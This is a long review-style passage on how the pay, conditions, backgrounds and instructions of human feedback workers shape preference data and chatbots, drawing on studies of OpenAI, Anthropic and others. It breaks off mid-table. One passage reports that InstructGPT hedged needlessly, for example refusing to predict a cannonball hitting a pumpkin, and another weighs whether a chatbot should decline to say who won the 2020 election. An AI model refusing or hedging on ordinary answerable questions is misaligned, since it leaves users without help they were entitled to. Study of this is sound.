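Workers can save time by letting a chatbot do the task. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 33 to 46 per cent of crowd workers had done so on a text-summarising task. Asking workers not to use chatbots helped only partly, since nearly half carried on covertly, according to *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (Chan, Di and colleagues, 2025). Those estimates are old for this field, and today's chatbots write much better summaries. They also concern a writing task. Choosing between two answers takes little typing, so a chatbot saves less time there, but a worker who has to justify a score in up to 250 words has a similar reason to use one.

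Better pay wouldn't necessarily stop workers from using chatbots to cheat. If a summary pays $1 and takes ten minutes by hand or two with a chatbot, a worker can earn $6 an hour honestly or $30 by cheating. Doubling the rate per summary raises these to $12 and $60. Paying by the hour removes most of this temptation, though it creates others. Higher pay could make workers more afraid of losing the job, but only if the vendor can catch them cheating.

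According to Wang and colleagues, the two vendors that supplied NVIDIA's workers took several measures to stop them from using chatbots to do the work. The paper doesn't describe these measures or say how well they worked. A vendor may keep such details quiet so that workers can't get round the measures, but outsiders then have no way to judge the labels.

Chan and colleagues tested software that openly helps workers answer surveys. Their "digital twins" use a person's earlier answers to predict how she would respond to new questions. In a test with 88 workers on Prolific, the twins answered about half of the questions, those where their predictions had the highest confidence, and the workers answered the rest. The twins' answers were off by an average of about one point on a seven-point scale. Chan and colleagues consider this highly accurate, but one point is enough to turn mild agreement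 into no opinion. An error of that size could reverse a preference label, where a buyer may care whether an answer is slightly better or slightly worse.

### Rater state bias

Sharma and colleagues found that people who compare answers tend to favour those that agree with a user's stated views. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that the rater's condition matters too, and that people under long strain, for example from reading about abuse or suicide, may come to prefer answers that comfort the user immediately and delay practical advice. A chatbot trained on their choices would then be more soothing than one trained on the choices of calmer raters, mostly in conversations about distress.

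To illustrate the proposal, suppose calm raters split evenly between a comforting answer and a practical one. Suppose also that one label in five comes from a rater under strain, and that strain raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer by 15 percentage points. The overall chance then rises from 50 to 53 per cent. A reward model that fits these labels exactly gives the comforting answer a reward advantage of ln(0.53/0.47), or 0.12. Collecting more labels under the same conditions won't remove this advantage, because strain shifts raters toward the same answer.

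Tuning can then enlarge the difference. Developers usually penalise a chatbot for moving too far from its earlier version. In the paper's formula, an advantage of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by about 1.1 when this penalty has a strength of 1, but by about 3.3 when it has a strength of 0.1.

These numbers are invented. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have a hypothesis and an audit plan but no data so far. Most evidence of psychological harm comes from people who moderate posts or label violent text, and nobody has shown that such harm affects how people compare chatbot answers. Their planned pilot would give 200 prompts, on subjects such as grief, loneliness and plain facts, to three versions of the open model Tulu 3 to test whether their measures of comforting language work. It couldn't show that raters' distress had caused any difference, partly because the chatbot GPT-4o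 judged many of the comparisons used to train the model.

A direct test of whether reading distressing material makes raters prefer comforting answers would need a vendor's records of what each rater had read and when. If the effect is real, the preference should grow with the amount of such material a rater has seen. If her labels stay stable after allowing for the topic, the chatbot version and changes in the instructions, the hypothesis is probably wrong.

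### Careless error and honest disagreement

Better conditions can reduce carelessness, but some disagreement should remain, because two careful workers with different tastes can give different labels that are both accurate. Liu and colleagues, who tested golden questions, note that noise in preference labels often exceeds 20 per cent. Labels from workers who click without reading are defects, but the number of disagreements doesn't show how many come from careless work.

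In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that even careful workers sometimes record something other than a preference. A worker may have no opinion about two routine greetings but pick one because the task requires a choice, and that label should count for little or nothing. She may form an opinion on the spot that would change if the answers appeared in a different order, in which case the buyer needs a better way of asking. Or she may take "helpful" to mean informative while a colleague takes it to mean kind, in which case the buyer needs to say which meaning it wants.

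Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent raters in two existing datasets. Removing the most inconsistent ones changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing any group of raters would flip some close votes, but they found that the inconsistency also leaned in one direction, so it wouldn't average out. Their result doesn't show that the remaining raters were right. People may be inconsistent because a question is hard, and a buyer who drops them could lose the raters who saw both sides.

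Researchers often measure the quality of feedback by how much workers agree, which can make experiments on working conditions misleading. A vendor could improve the data and raise agreement by giving workers more time to read, but it could also raise agreement without improving the data by dismissing anyone who sees things differently.

### From working conditions to the finished chatbot

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned feedback workers to different pay, hours or deadlines, trained a chatbot on each group's labels and compared the chatbots. The belief that bad conditions make worse chatbots therefore depends on combining studies of how conditions affect labels with studies of how labels affect chatbots.

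Kern and colleagues came closest to testing this, although they varied the layout of the task and paid everyone a fixed hourly wage. Five groups of workers labelled the same 3,000 tweets. One group answered two questions about each tweet on a single screen, and the others answered them separately. The researchers trained a separate model on each group's labels and tested all five on new tweets. The model trained on the single-screen group's labels was 77.2 per cent accurate at recognising offensive language, on a measure where guessing scores 50, while the others scored between 79.2 and 80.2 per cent. A small change in how people worked did therefore affect the model's accuracy. But these models only sorted tweets into categories, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of what would happen with a chatbot.

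There is some evidence for the last step, from the reward model to the chatbot. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) tuned a chatbot with each of four reward models. The reward models agreed with the study's cleaned-up preference labels between 46 and 78 per cent of the time, and the chatbots' overall scores rose with that agreement. But on prompts about helpfulness alone, the second-best reward model produced the best chatbot. GPT-4 helped to decide which labels were correct, and a reward model scored the chatbots, so people judged neither the labels nor the chatbots. The four reward models also came from different developers, so the labels they were trained on may not have been the main difference between them.

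A vendor could test whether more time improves feedback by randomly giving some workers on a large project twice as long for each task. The buyer would train one chatbot on each group's labels, and new raters who didn't know which was which would compare the two. The second round of training would cost the most, but the buyer could try it on a small model first.

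## Whose judgment the labels record

A well-paid worker with plenty of time may still record a judgment that isn't her own. Suppose she prefers the first of two answers but expects the buyer to prefer the second. If she could lose the job for disagreeing with the buyer, she has a good reason to choose the second. The reward model then learns from her guess about the buyer's taste, because a preference label doesn't show whether the preference is the worker's own.

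### Labelling as the buyer would

In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Milagros Miceli and Julian Posada argue that the way companies organise data work encourages this kind of guessing. The philosopher Michel Foucault used "dispositif" to mean a set of rules, habits, people and objects that makes one way of doing things seem natural. In data work, the set includes the written instructions, the software and the workers' need for money, which together lead workers to label as the buyer wants.

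Miceli and Posada did their fieldwork between 2019 and 2021 on three platforms in Venezuela and at an outsourcing firm in Buenos Aires. They analysed 210 instruction documents, tried some of the tasks themselves, and interviewed 41 workers, six managers and eight people who order data.

Some instructions contradicted what workers knew. Gonzalo, who labelled hateful posts from Venezuela, said the buyer would not count a sentence like "kick the latinos out" as hateful, although a Latino would read it differently. If he followed his own reading, the buyer would mark his work as wrong. Many of these tasks defined hate speech by the characteristics that American law protects. In another task, a buyer told workers who were labelling racist images not to count a meme showing figures in Jewish skullcaps inside an oven. The buyer may have wanted to deal with antisemitism separately, but the workers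 had no way to ask.

The software gave workers little room to disagree. They chose from a fixed menu of labels, and two of the platforms displayed each worker's accuracy score at the top of the screen. The platforms calculated accuracy by showing workers the same item twice and by comparing their labels with known answers and with other workers' labels. Contract economists recommend much the same checks for catching careless work. To protect their scores, workers shared guides in Spanish on how to answer, so they may agree with one another only because they have read the same guide.

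Workers followed instructions they disliked because they couldn't afford to lose the job. They earned about $20 a week on average when, by their estimate, Venezuela's minimum wage was about $1 a month. One worker paid for her insulin out of this income. Another lost his account and the money in it, but didn't ask why because he believed asking questions could lead to a ban. One set of instructions included both the assurance that "we value your individual opinion" and a warning that workers who gave low-quality responses would be "banned and not paid".

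### When workers agree with the instructions

Miceli had already studied these pressures in offices, where managers rather than software check the work. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) reports on several weeks of fieldwork at annotation companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia, and on 24 interviews with workers, managers and the staff of a company that uses labelled images.

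One buyer in Sofia wanted workers to label faces in photographs by sex, age group and ethnicity. The list of ethnicities was "Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino, Afroamerican". It had no separate entry for people from the Middle East, the region about 98 per cent of the company's workers came from. Yet the worker who managed the project said the labelling was easy and that nobody had asked him a question about it.

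When a potential buyer let workers at a company in Buenos Aires invent their own categories for vehicles at a petrol station, the workers still tried to label as the buyer would. They weren't sure whether an SUV was a car or whether an ambulance needed its own category, and they worried about what the buyer expected. The company's quality analyst said, "We try to guess what the client would value the most".

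Miceli and colleagues conclude that workers come to see the buyer's categories as natural. This is hard to test, because they can count open disagreement as a sign that the buyer imposed its view and agreement as a sign that workers have absorbed it. Workers may also label a car door as damaged simply because they think it is. Gonzalo's case is better evidence, because he had a different opinion and knew that acting on it would count against him. The two studies also share some evidence, including an interview with the founder of the company in Sofia.

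Workers are often right to follow the buyer's view. A company that trains software to find scratches on cars needs every worker to outline them the same way. Comparing two chatbot answers leaves more room for opinion, and if the buyer wants to know what people like, a worker who guesses at the expected answer defeats the purpose. Few of the tasks in these studies resembled such a comparison. The closest asked workers which of two lists of search suggestions was better.

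### What buyers think of the workers

Many buyers don't know whose opinions they are collecting. For *The Problems with Proxies* (2024), Rothschild, Wang and colleagues interviewed 52 people in the United States who had ordered data for AI systems through crowdsourcing sites. Thirty-eight worked on research and 14 on commercial products, and 46 had used Mechanical Turk. Many interviewees thought of the workers as "the general public". One had "no idea" who was doing the tasks, and another called the workers "strangers on the platform".

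Buyers were much more definite about the workers they wanted to keep out, the "bad actors" who cheated or clicked at random. When they liked the results, they praised the data, and in 52 interviews nobody described an individual worker as good. Some academics objected to workers who did the tasks mainly for money, although these academics had recruited them by offering pay.

Buyers used rough signs of identity and skill to find workers they could trust. Some accepted only native English speakers. One buyer posted tasks during British, American and Australian working hours to reach people there, then tried to judge workers' ethnic background from their writing. Buyers also recorded keystrokes, looked for patterns in multiple-choice answers and rejected labels that differed from the majority's or from their own.

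Buyers disagreed about what made a worker reliable. One required at least 50 completed tasks and another required 1,000. The minimum approval rating, the share of a worker's past tasks that buyers had accepted, ranged from 95 to 99 per cent. A careful worker who had 20 of her 1,000 tasks rejected because she honestly disagreed with the majority would have a rating of 98 per cent. The strictest buyer, who wanted to reach the general public, would have excluded her.

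Graduate students carried out most of these interviews and found many of the participants through their own contacts, so the sample leans towards American universities. The participants ran their own small projects on a site that has since closed. Staff who order feedback for large developers may know their workers better than they did.

### OpenAI's 40 contractors

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the fullest early account of such a project by a large developer. It describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and Scale AI, and kept the group small so that the researchers could stay in close contact with them.

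OpenAI chose the contractors with four tests:

- They marked which texts were sensitive, for instance because they were sexual, violent or political, and the researchers compared the results with their own.
- They ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
- They wrote replies to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
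- They named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI couldn't legally hire by demographic group, so it used this question to look for a broad range of knowledge.

The researchers looked for at least 75 per cent agreement on the first two tests and a grade of 6 on the third, but treated these as guides rather than strict limits.

The contractors wrote example answers for some prompts and ranked model answers for others. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and more than 96 per cent were in English. A contractor usually ranked between four and nine answers at once, which gave OpenAI between six and 36 pairwise comparisons per task. Because of the cost, most comparisons were judged by only one contractor, so nobody could tell which ones other contractors would have disputed.

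OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks when they judged the finished models. The same person could therefore prefer one answer in training and another in testing without changing her opinion of either. Ouyang and colleagues explain that prioritising harmlessness in training would have meant deciding when the model should refuse a request, which they left for later work.

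The published instructions for judging finished models are detailed. For example, a good answer shouldn't ramble or assume that "football" means the American game. Contractors were to choose a more helpful answer over a more truthful or harmless one only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medical advice. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which answer they would "rather receive from a customer assistant". The researchers settled other doubtful cases in a shared chat room.

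OpenAI told its contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. InstructGPT often hedged when it had no need to. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. The researchers suspected that the instruction was partly responsible, though they didn't test this by training a model without it.

The screened contractors agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. OpenAI hired a second group from the same vendors without giving them the screening tests, and they agreed with one another 77.3 per cent of the time. Screening people for agreement with the researchers therefore doesn't seem to have produced an unusually uniform group. The second group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first did.

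In a further test, the researchers divided the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of the excluded group with 69.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 72.4 per cent for the groups they were trained on. So the reward models had mostly learned preferences that the contractors shared. But both tests used people doing the same job for the same company, so the tests can't show how well the results would hold for the public.

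Nineteen of the contractors answered a voluntary survey. The published nationality percentages are consistent with 18 answers, from four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans, and one person each from seven other countries. Fourteen of the 19 were under 35, and none was 65 or older. Nearly nine in ten had a degree, and a similar share felt fairly paid. The survey was anonymous, but people who liked the job may have been more likely to answer it.

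Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors didn't represent everyone the model would affect. They write that they were aligning the model partly "to our preferences, as the researchers", since they wrote the instructions and answered the contractors' questions. Customers also influenced the result, because their prompts determined what the contractors judged.

### Anthropic's most prolific workers

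A month later, Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described a project that gave workers more freedom, mostly letting them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. At each turn of a chat with a model, workers chose between two possible replies. In the helpfulness task, they chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the other task, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful reply.

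Most of the data came from experienced Mechanical Turk workers in the United States. Anthropic found that about 20 people had produced some 80 per cent of it. The researchers read samples of the workers' conversations and kept the workers who wrote well and on varied subjects, because they believed these workers would also judge answers well. They did not select workers for agreeing with the researchers' own judgments.

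The dataset contained about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmfulness. If the 80 per cent share held throughout, the 20 main workers averaged around 6,500 comparisons each, while NVIDIA's workers made a few dozen at most. Anthropic hoped for the "wisdom of the crowd", but one person with an unusual dislike of long answers, say, could noticeably affect a dataset like this.

| | OpenAI's InstructGPT | Anthropic's 2022 data |
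|---|---|---|
| Main workers | About 40 contractors | About 20 people, who supplied some 80% of the data |
| Basis for choosing them | Agreement with researchers, written replies and knowledge of sensitive speech | Quality and variety of their writing |
| Meaning of "helpful" | Set out in detailed instructions | Mostly left to the workers |
| Measured agreement | 72.6% among the contractors | About 63% between workers and researchers |

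The two agreement rates measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that Anthropic's workers were less careful. Still, 63 per cent is low, since random choices would agree half the time. Bai and colleagues measured it on only about 320 comparisons, which they suspect were harder than usual. The workers' freedom to interpret "helpful" probably lowered agreement too. Some choices were plainly mistaken. Workers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work, even though Anthropic had told them that "lying isn't helpful".

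Four years later, outsiders still rely heavily on these two accounts. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, finds that developers' technical reports often explain such choices only partly or not at all. The company projects Coyne classifies date from 2019 to 2022. Anthropic has listed the kinds of work its workers do for a recent Claude model, but the list doesn't show how the company chose them or what it did when they disagreed. NVIDIA's published guidelines show that a developer can disclose much more.

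### Extension, evidence or authority

Disagreement between a worker and a researcher is a problem only if the worker was supposed to judge as the researcher would. Coyne distinguishes three roles workers can have.

If workers are an *extension* of the designers, they apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge, and the designers can overrule them whenever they like. If workers provide *evidence*, they know something the designers don't, which may be a fact, such as the right dose of a medicine, or what a community thinks. The designers should then take a surprising label seriously, because it could show that they were wrong. If workers have *authority*, their decision counts because they represent the public, and the designers should follow it even if they think it mistaken. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature.

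One of Coyne's examples is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 American presidential election or refuse to discuss it. Suppose 70 of 100 workers prefer an answer that says Joe Biden won to one that politely declines.

| Role of the workers | Whom to recruit | What to ask | What to do about the 30 who disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who agree with the company on test cases | Which answer best fits company policy? | Treat whichever side departs from the policy as mistaken |
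| Evidence about a fact | People who know about elections | Is the first answer true? | Go with the majority unless there is better evidence |
| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or good judges of opinion | Would most people find a refusal acceptable? | Keep the 70–30 split, because it is what the developer wanted to learn |
| Authority | A randomly chosen, representative group | Should the chatbot answer or decline? | Apply a fair voting rule and accept the result |

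These choices affect the reward model, because the 30 minority labels reduce the first answer's reward advantage only if the developer keeps them in the data.

Coyne recommends authority for this prompt. Biden's victory is a fact, but that doesn't settle whether a company's chatbot should take a position on a subject many of its users dispute. Since the decision could affect public debate, Coyne thinks the public should make it.

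Critics could reply that a majority might vote to keep a true answer from everyone. Coyne allows that the workers' discretion should have limits, but a developer would have to set them in advance. It would also have to decide which public should vote, since people all over the world use the same chatbot. The survey of OpenAI's contractors found only three Americans. Anthropic's 20 main workers lived in the United States, but they had become important by doing the most tasks. Neither group had much claim to decide this question for the American public.

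Coyne classifies InstructGPT as mainly extension, because OpenAI selected workers who agreed with its researchers. Coyne classifies Anthropic's project as evidence, because its workers used their own judgment. Both classifications are simplifications. OpenAI also looked for people who could recognise speech that would offend groups its researchers might know less about, which makes sense only if those people knew something the researchers didn't. Coyne's two main examples of authority come from research proposals, one of which was for software to detect toxic comments.

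A project that mixes the roles can defeat its own purpose. If a developer wants workers to speak for the public but dismisses those who disagree with its staff, it will mostly hear its own opinion. It may then tell users that the public chose how the chatbot behaves, and so avoid responsibility for its own decision. Vague instructions also cause trouble, because a worker asked only for the less harmful answer doesn't know whether to apply company policy, her neighbours' standards or her own. Coyne gives OpenAI's instructions as an example, which seems a little harsh, since they go on to define each term over most of a page.

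Coyne proposes collecting different judgments separately. The company's own staff could set the chatbot's tone, doctors could check doses, and a representative sample could say which song lyrics are offensive. This would cost more than asking one group which answer is better. The developer would also have to decide how much each judgment counts when, for example, the most accurate answer is also the most offensive. Coyne leaves open who should make that decision, but points out that workers already make it, without being asked to, whenever they give a single overall preference.

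## Whether workers' backgrounds change what models say

If workers decide how to weigh accuracy against offence each time they pick an answer, a chatbot's behaviour may depend on who they are. Suppose 70 per cent of group X prefer answer A to answer B, but only 20 per cent of group Y do. In a workforce that is 80 per cent X and 20 per cent Y, 60 per cent of the labels will favour A. With equal numbers from each group, only 45 per cent will. Most labels will favour B once Y makes up more than 40 per cent of the workforce.

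Training can turn this into a much larger difference in the finished chatbot. A reward model that fits the labels exactly scores answer A higher than the alternative by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, when X dominates, and lower by 0.20 when the groups are equal. If a chatbot starts out equally likely to give either answer and is tuned with the weak penalty (0.1) from the earlier example about raters under strain, it will end up giving answer A 98 per cent of the time when X dominates and 12 per cent when the groups are equal.

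The mix of workers changes the result in this example because the two groups' preferences are so far apart. If 55 per cent of Y preferred A, then A would win with any mix. The example also assumes that workers record their own opinions. Members of X and Y may give the same label if the instructions settle the choice, or if the buyer has screened people for agreement with its researchers, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

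### Chatbots and opinion polls

An early study, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), put survey questions to language models and compared their answers with the public's to see whose they resembled. Developers had tuned some of these models on human feedback to bring them closer to people, but the tuning seemed to make their answers less like the public's. One tuned OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, gave Joe Biden an approval rating of more than 99 per cent.

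It's unlikely that 99 per cent of OpenAI's workers approved of Biden. A figure like this could come from a workforce with quite ordinary opinions if training turned a 60 per cent majority into an answer the model gives 98 per cent of the time. OpenAI's choice of prompts, instructions or training method could also have contributed.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) examines the reward models that help to train chatbots. It finds that they match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly, and that prompting them to favour a particular group's views isn't enough to fix this. The mismatch has therefore persisted since the models of 2023, but its cause is still unclear. A model may give the answers of a liberal graduate because liberal graduates rated its output, or because they wrote much of the web text it learned from.

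### Records of who rated what

To separate these explanations, researchers need to know who gave each rating, and most preference datasets don't include that. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) was an early exception. It covers 1,500 English-speaking crowd workers from many countries, including two samples that match the British and American censuses. A pseudonymous number links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. The researchers concentrated on controversial subjects, where they expected people to disagree, and gave workers no guidelines on what makes a good answer.

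*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces the Community Alignment dataset, which is larger and multilingual. Several people rated the same prompts and explained their choices in their own words. This overlap is useful because two groups who talk to a chatbot about different subjects may rate it differently even if their tastes are the same. According to *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), PRISM records more about each person, including age, gender, ethnicity, location and education, but Community Alignment adds political views.

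The same project compared the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries with the output of 21 models, and found that people's preferences varied far more than the models' answers. This limits what even a diverse workforce can teach a model. Suppose a woman asks whether to take a job far from her ageing parents, and both candidate answers tell her to follow her ambitions. A rater who thinks family should come first can only pick the better-written answer, and the label won't show that the rater disagrees with both. The researchers found that the usual ways of collecting preferences fail to pick up such differences, even on values that divide people politically. They had more success when they chose candidate answers that differed more.

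This also means that an experiment can find no effect of workers' backgrounds because the workers were shown answers they had no reason to disagree about. A developer that recruits in 20 more countries but shows everyone the same two kinds of answer may get much the same labels as before.

Groups of workers don't always differ in their overall choices. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) collected about 23,000 judgments by having ten people choose the better of two actions in each of many everyday situations. One action showed a particular trait and the other didn't. People of different ages and genders chose the action showing the trait about equally often. Most of them lived in the United States or Britain, so the result is weak evidence about other countries. Equal averages can also hide disagreement. If one group favours bluntness at work but not at home,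 and another favours the reverse, both may choose the blunt action half the time.

### Training on one group's ratings

The most direct evidence comes from training the same model on different groups' ratings. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five answers to prompts about gender, marking on a five-point scale how far they agreed that each answer was toxic, stereotyped, helpful, sensitive and emotionally aware. Many of the prompts were hostile, such as one that asked why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". Some of the answers were offensive too, because they came from a model without safety training.

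At least two people rated each answer, and their ratings differed in 85 per cent of cases. Some of the disagreement was associated with raters' gender, politics and race. Ali and colleagues write that men rated responses as 18 per cent less toxic than women did, but this figure refers to odds, which makes the gap sound larger than it was. If half of the women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 45 per cent of similar men would. On the same basis, if half of liberals called an answer emotionally aware, about 56 per cent of conservatives would, and if half of White participants did, about 59 per cent of Black participants would. These gaps are far smaller than the 50 points between X and Y.

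Living in Germany rather than the United States made no significant difference to any of the five ratings after the researchers controlled for age, gender, politics and ethnicity. The largest age gap is hard to interpret. People in their fifties were much less likely than those under 31 to find an answer helpful, but people over 60 were not. This pattern may be due to chance, since there were only 94 people in their fifties and 46 over 60.

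Ali and colleagues then trained seven small models on one group's ratings at a time, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on people's preferences without a separate reward model. The two groups in each comparison supplied equal numbers of ratings. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1 and marked whether each was emotionally aware. The researchers also varied the rating scale, how they combined ratings, and the training method. One of the training methods was GRPO, which is similar to the method NVIDIA used.

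| What the researchers varied | Quality scored | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Women's or men's ratings | Toxicity | 0.035 |
| Five-point or two-point scale | Toxicity | 0.044 |
| All ratings or only the majority's | Toxicity | 0.084 |
| DPO or GRPO | Toxicity | 0.139 |
| White or Black participants' ratings | Emotional awareness | 0.046 |
| Liberals' or conservatives' ratings | Emotional awareness | 0.049 |
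| DPO or GRPO | Emotional awareness | 0.055 |

Models trained on women's ratings were slightly less toxic, and models trained on the ratings of liberals or White participants showed emotional awareness in about five more of every 100 answers. Each of the technical choices affected toxicity more than the raters' gender did, but the choice of training method affected emotional awareness only slightly more than the raters' politics or ethnicity did. The effects were also narrow. For example, models trained on women's toxicity ratings were no more or less emotionally aware.

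The comparison of technical choices isn't entirely fair, because keeping every rating gave the researchers more training examples than keeping one majority verdict per answer. The larger dataset may explain part of the 0.084. When they kept only the answers on which everyone agreed, toxicity fell by 0.039 from its level before training, compared with 0.242 when they kept every rating. But only about 260 answers had full agreement.

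The differences between groups are hard to interpret. Black and conservative participants were more likely to call an answer emotionally aware, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on emotional awareness. Perhaps generous ratings give a model less information about which answers are best. Or perhaps GPT-4o-mini, which did the scoring, applied a standard closer to that of White liberals, in which case the other models had learned a different standard rather than a lower one. The researchers checked its scores against two human experts on 50 answers and found 85 per cent agreement, but they don't report the experts' backgrounds. The ethnic comparison also used little data, since only 138 participants were Black and each rated five answers.

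The experiment replaced one group entirely with another, on subjects and qualities where the researchers already knew that the groups differed. A developer is more likely to change the mix of raters. If the effect is proportional to the change in the mix, raising the share of women among the raters from 30 to 50 per cent would lower toxicity by about 0.007. But Germans and Americans may be more like each other than like workers in Kenya or the Philippines, so differences between the countries where feedback work takes place could be larger.

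Members of the same group also disagreed with one another. Agreement on toxicity within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. When a workforce is small, the choice of individuals therefore matters more than the choice of group. If a population is evenly split between two answers and a developer recruits 20 people at random, about the number who supplied most of Anthropic's 2022 data, the share who prefer one answer will typically differ from 50 per cent by about 11 points by chance. That is more than any of the gaps between political, gender or ethnic groups that Ali and colleagues found in ratings of toxicity and emotional awareness.

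### The word "delve"

The best-known claim about workers' backgrounds concerns vocabulary. In March 2024, Jeremy Nguyen of Swinburne University of Technology pointed out how often ChatGPT used the word "delve". By then, about one in 200 articles on the medical research site PubMed contained it, at least ten times the share of a few years earlier. In a blog post on the debate, Willison recalls that when the investor Paul Graham suggested the word was a sign of bad writing, Nigerians on Twitter objected that it is a normal part of formal Nigerian English.

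The journalist Alex Hern offered an explanation in a Guardian newsletter that April, also published on AOL as *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*. He argued that AI companies outsource feedback work to low-wage English-speaking countries, that "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English, and that the workers had passed their use of the word on to the models. The result, he wrote, was a system that "writes slightly like an African".

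Hern gave no word counts and didn't show that Nigerians had worked on ChatGPT. The only worker in the newsletter, Mophat Okinyi, was a content moderator in Nairobi. The Kenyan team that labelled toxic text for OpenAI was training a filter, and that work would not have taught ChatGPT how to write.

The explanation holds only if "delve" is more common in the workers' English than elsewhere. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched texts from different English-speaking countries for "delve" and 20 other words that ChatGPT overuses. They found no sign that the words were especially common in any country, though most countries' samples contained only about a million words. Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, found "delve" about four times as often in Nigerian texts as in American ones. But the Nigerian figure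 comes from five pairs of neighbouring words that contained "delve". Each use normally appears in two pairs, one with the word before it and one with the word after, so the 400,000 words of Nigerian text probably contained only two or three uses.

This explanation also requires workers to prefer answers that contain the word. Juzek and Ward asked 201 people in India to choose between two versions of a scientific abstract, one with several of the 21 words and one without. They found no clear preference overall, but when the first sentence contained "delve", about 58 per cent chose the version without it. Juzek and Ward suspect that people had already learned to associate the word with chatbots, so the study can't show what raters thought of it before ChatGPT's release.

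### A second test, with African raters

*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) identifies words that become more common during tuning. Juzek and Ward gave the first halves of nearly 10,000 PubMed abstracts to two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one before and one after tuning, and had each model continue them. The tuned version used "nuanced" about 51 times per million words, and the untuned one used it less than once. "Underscore" rose from about 4 uses per million to 125.

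They then had the tuned model write hundreds of versions of the same abstracts and picked 30 pairs of similar length. In each pair, one version had many of the words that tuning had made more common and the other had few. They recruited 400 people, 90 per cent from African countries and 10 per cent from Southeast Asia, to resemble the people who do feedback work. After they removed those who failed attention checks or answered too fast, 4,039 choices remained, of which 52.4 per cent favoured the version with more of the words.

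Juzek and Ward argue that a preference this slight could shape a model once training has amplified it. In the same idealised calculation as before, a split of 52.4 to 47.6 would multiply the odds of the favoured version by about 2.6. That makes the mechanism plausible, but the increase is much smaller than the rise in "nuanced", which was more than 80-fold. Raters also tended to reject that word, choosing the wordier version 46.6 per cent of the time when it contained "nuanced" and 54.5 per cent when it didn't.

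The preference itself is also less certain than Juzek and Ward's main test suggests, because that test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each person made up to 20 of them. They ran a second analysis that allows for differences between people and between pairs. Its published figures imply a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the true share could be 50 per cent, which would mean no preference.

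Even a firm result wouldn't show that nationality caused the raters' choices, because nobody from Europe or North America rated the same pairs. Americans might have chosen the wordier versions just as often. The experiment also can't settle the argument about "delve", because Juzek and Ward removed every version that contained it or other words already well known as signs of AI writing.

They suggest other explanations. Feedback workers tend to be young, and most of the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so the model may have sped up a change that younger people had begun. Or the words may make a text sound learned, which appeals to anyone who has to judge unfamiliar writing quickly. In that case, giving workers more time might change a chatbot's vocabulary more than hiring in different countries would.

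### What happened after Nigerian workers lost access

Chooi tried to isolate the effect of Nigerian workers by comparing models released before and after March 2024, when Scale AI shut workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan out of Remotasks. Meta had released Llama 2 eight months earlier and released Llama 3.1 four months later. If Nigerians had helped to tune only Llama 2, tuning should have moved its style closer to Nigerian English than it moved Llama 3.1's.

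Chooi gave both models the same prompts, before and after tuning, and counted how often each pair of neighbouring words appeared in their answers. Chooi then used a standard measure of distance to compare these counts with those for Nigerian and American texts. On this measure, 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

| | Distance from Nigerian English | Distance from American English | How much closer to Nigerian |
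|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 before tuning | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2 after tuning | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1 before tuning | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1 after tuning | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

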